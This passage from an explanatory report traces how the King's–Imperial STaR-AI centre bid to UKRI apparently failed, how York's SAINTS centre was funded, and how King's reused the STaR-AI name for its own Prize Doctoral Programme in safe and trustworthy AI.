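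The bid almost certainly failed. UKRI funded 12 centres from the competition, and nothing published by King's or Imperial describes STaR-AI as one of them. By April 2024, around when a successful bidder would have been recruiting a new centre's first cohort, the STAI CDT was advertising at least four studentships "aligned" with the existing centre. All were at King's, and the centre funded none of them. King's has since used the STaR-AI name for a programme of its own.

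UKRI's reasons are not public, but the competition was strong. Five other bids among the 32 had "safety", "dependable", "responsible" or "trustworthy" in their titles. One was SAINTS, the University of York's plan to train 60 researchers to keep autonomous systems safe for as long as the systems are in use. SAINTS is now a UKRI centre, and York's *UKRI AI SAINTS CDT* calls it the UK's first PhD programme "wholly dedicated to the safety of AI". King's and Imperial had been training students in safe AI since 2019, so York's claim holds only if their programme was not wholly dedicated to safety.

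### The STaR-AI programme at King's

The new programme keeps the bid's name and much of its breadth. King's College London presents it as a King's Prize Doctoral Programme that builds on the success of the STAI CDT. Its specialists come from the Department of Informatics, the Department of Digital Humanities and the university's law school. It accepts applications from students in many disciplines and gives each doctoral student supervisors from more than one field. Some students work on new ways to verify that an AI system is safe, while others study the effect of AI on jobs or how people and AI can work together.

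King's Prize programmes train doctoral students in cohorts, using both the university's own money and outside funding. The first round brought in £2.3 million from industry and £17.7 million in "programmatic funding" (King's College London, *King's Doctoral College launches*, 2024), which probably means grants for whole programmes. Those sums cover every programme in the round, and STaR-AI's share of the scheme's money is not public.

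Its start date is also uncertain. UKRI was still considering the bid in the spring of 2023, so a replacement is unlikely to have begun before 2024. King's announced a third round of Prize programmes in October 2024. If STaR-AI was part of that round, its first students would have started in 2025 or later, but it may belong to an earlier one. The programme's page doesn't list a leader. Black is the obvious candidate because she led the bid, but no source confirms that she leads the programme.

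Imperial seems to have no part in the new programme. The page describes researchers "from across King's College London" and does not mention Imperial. The scheme does not rule out partners. King's used it to set up 12 studentships with the Rosalind Franklin Institute, whose students split their time equally between the two institutions, according to King's College London's *King's partner with the Rosalind Franklin Institute for new doctoral programme*. Imperial's absence must therefore have another cause, perhaps that each university now has to find its own money. Its absence leaves the programme without the three Imperial members of the bid, including the centre's current Deputy Director and the previous one.
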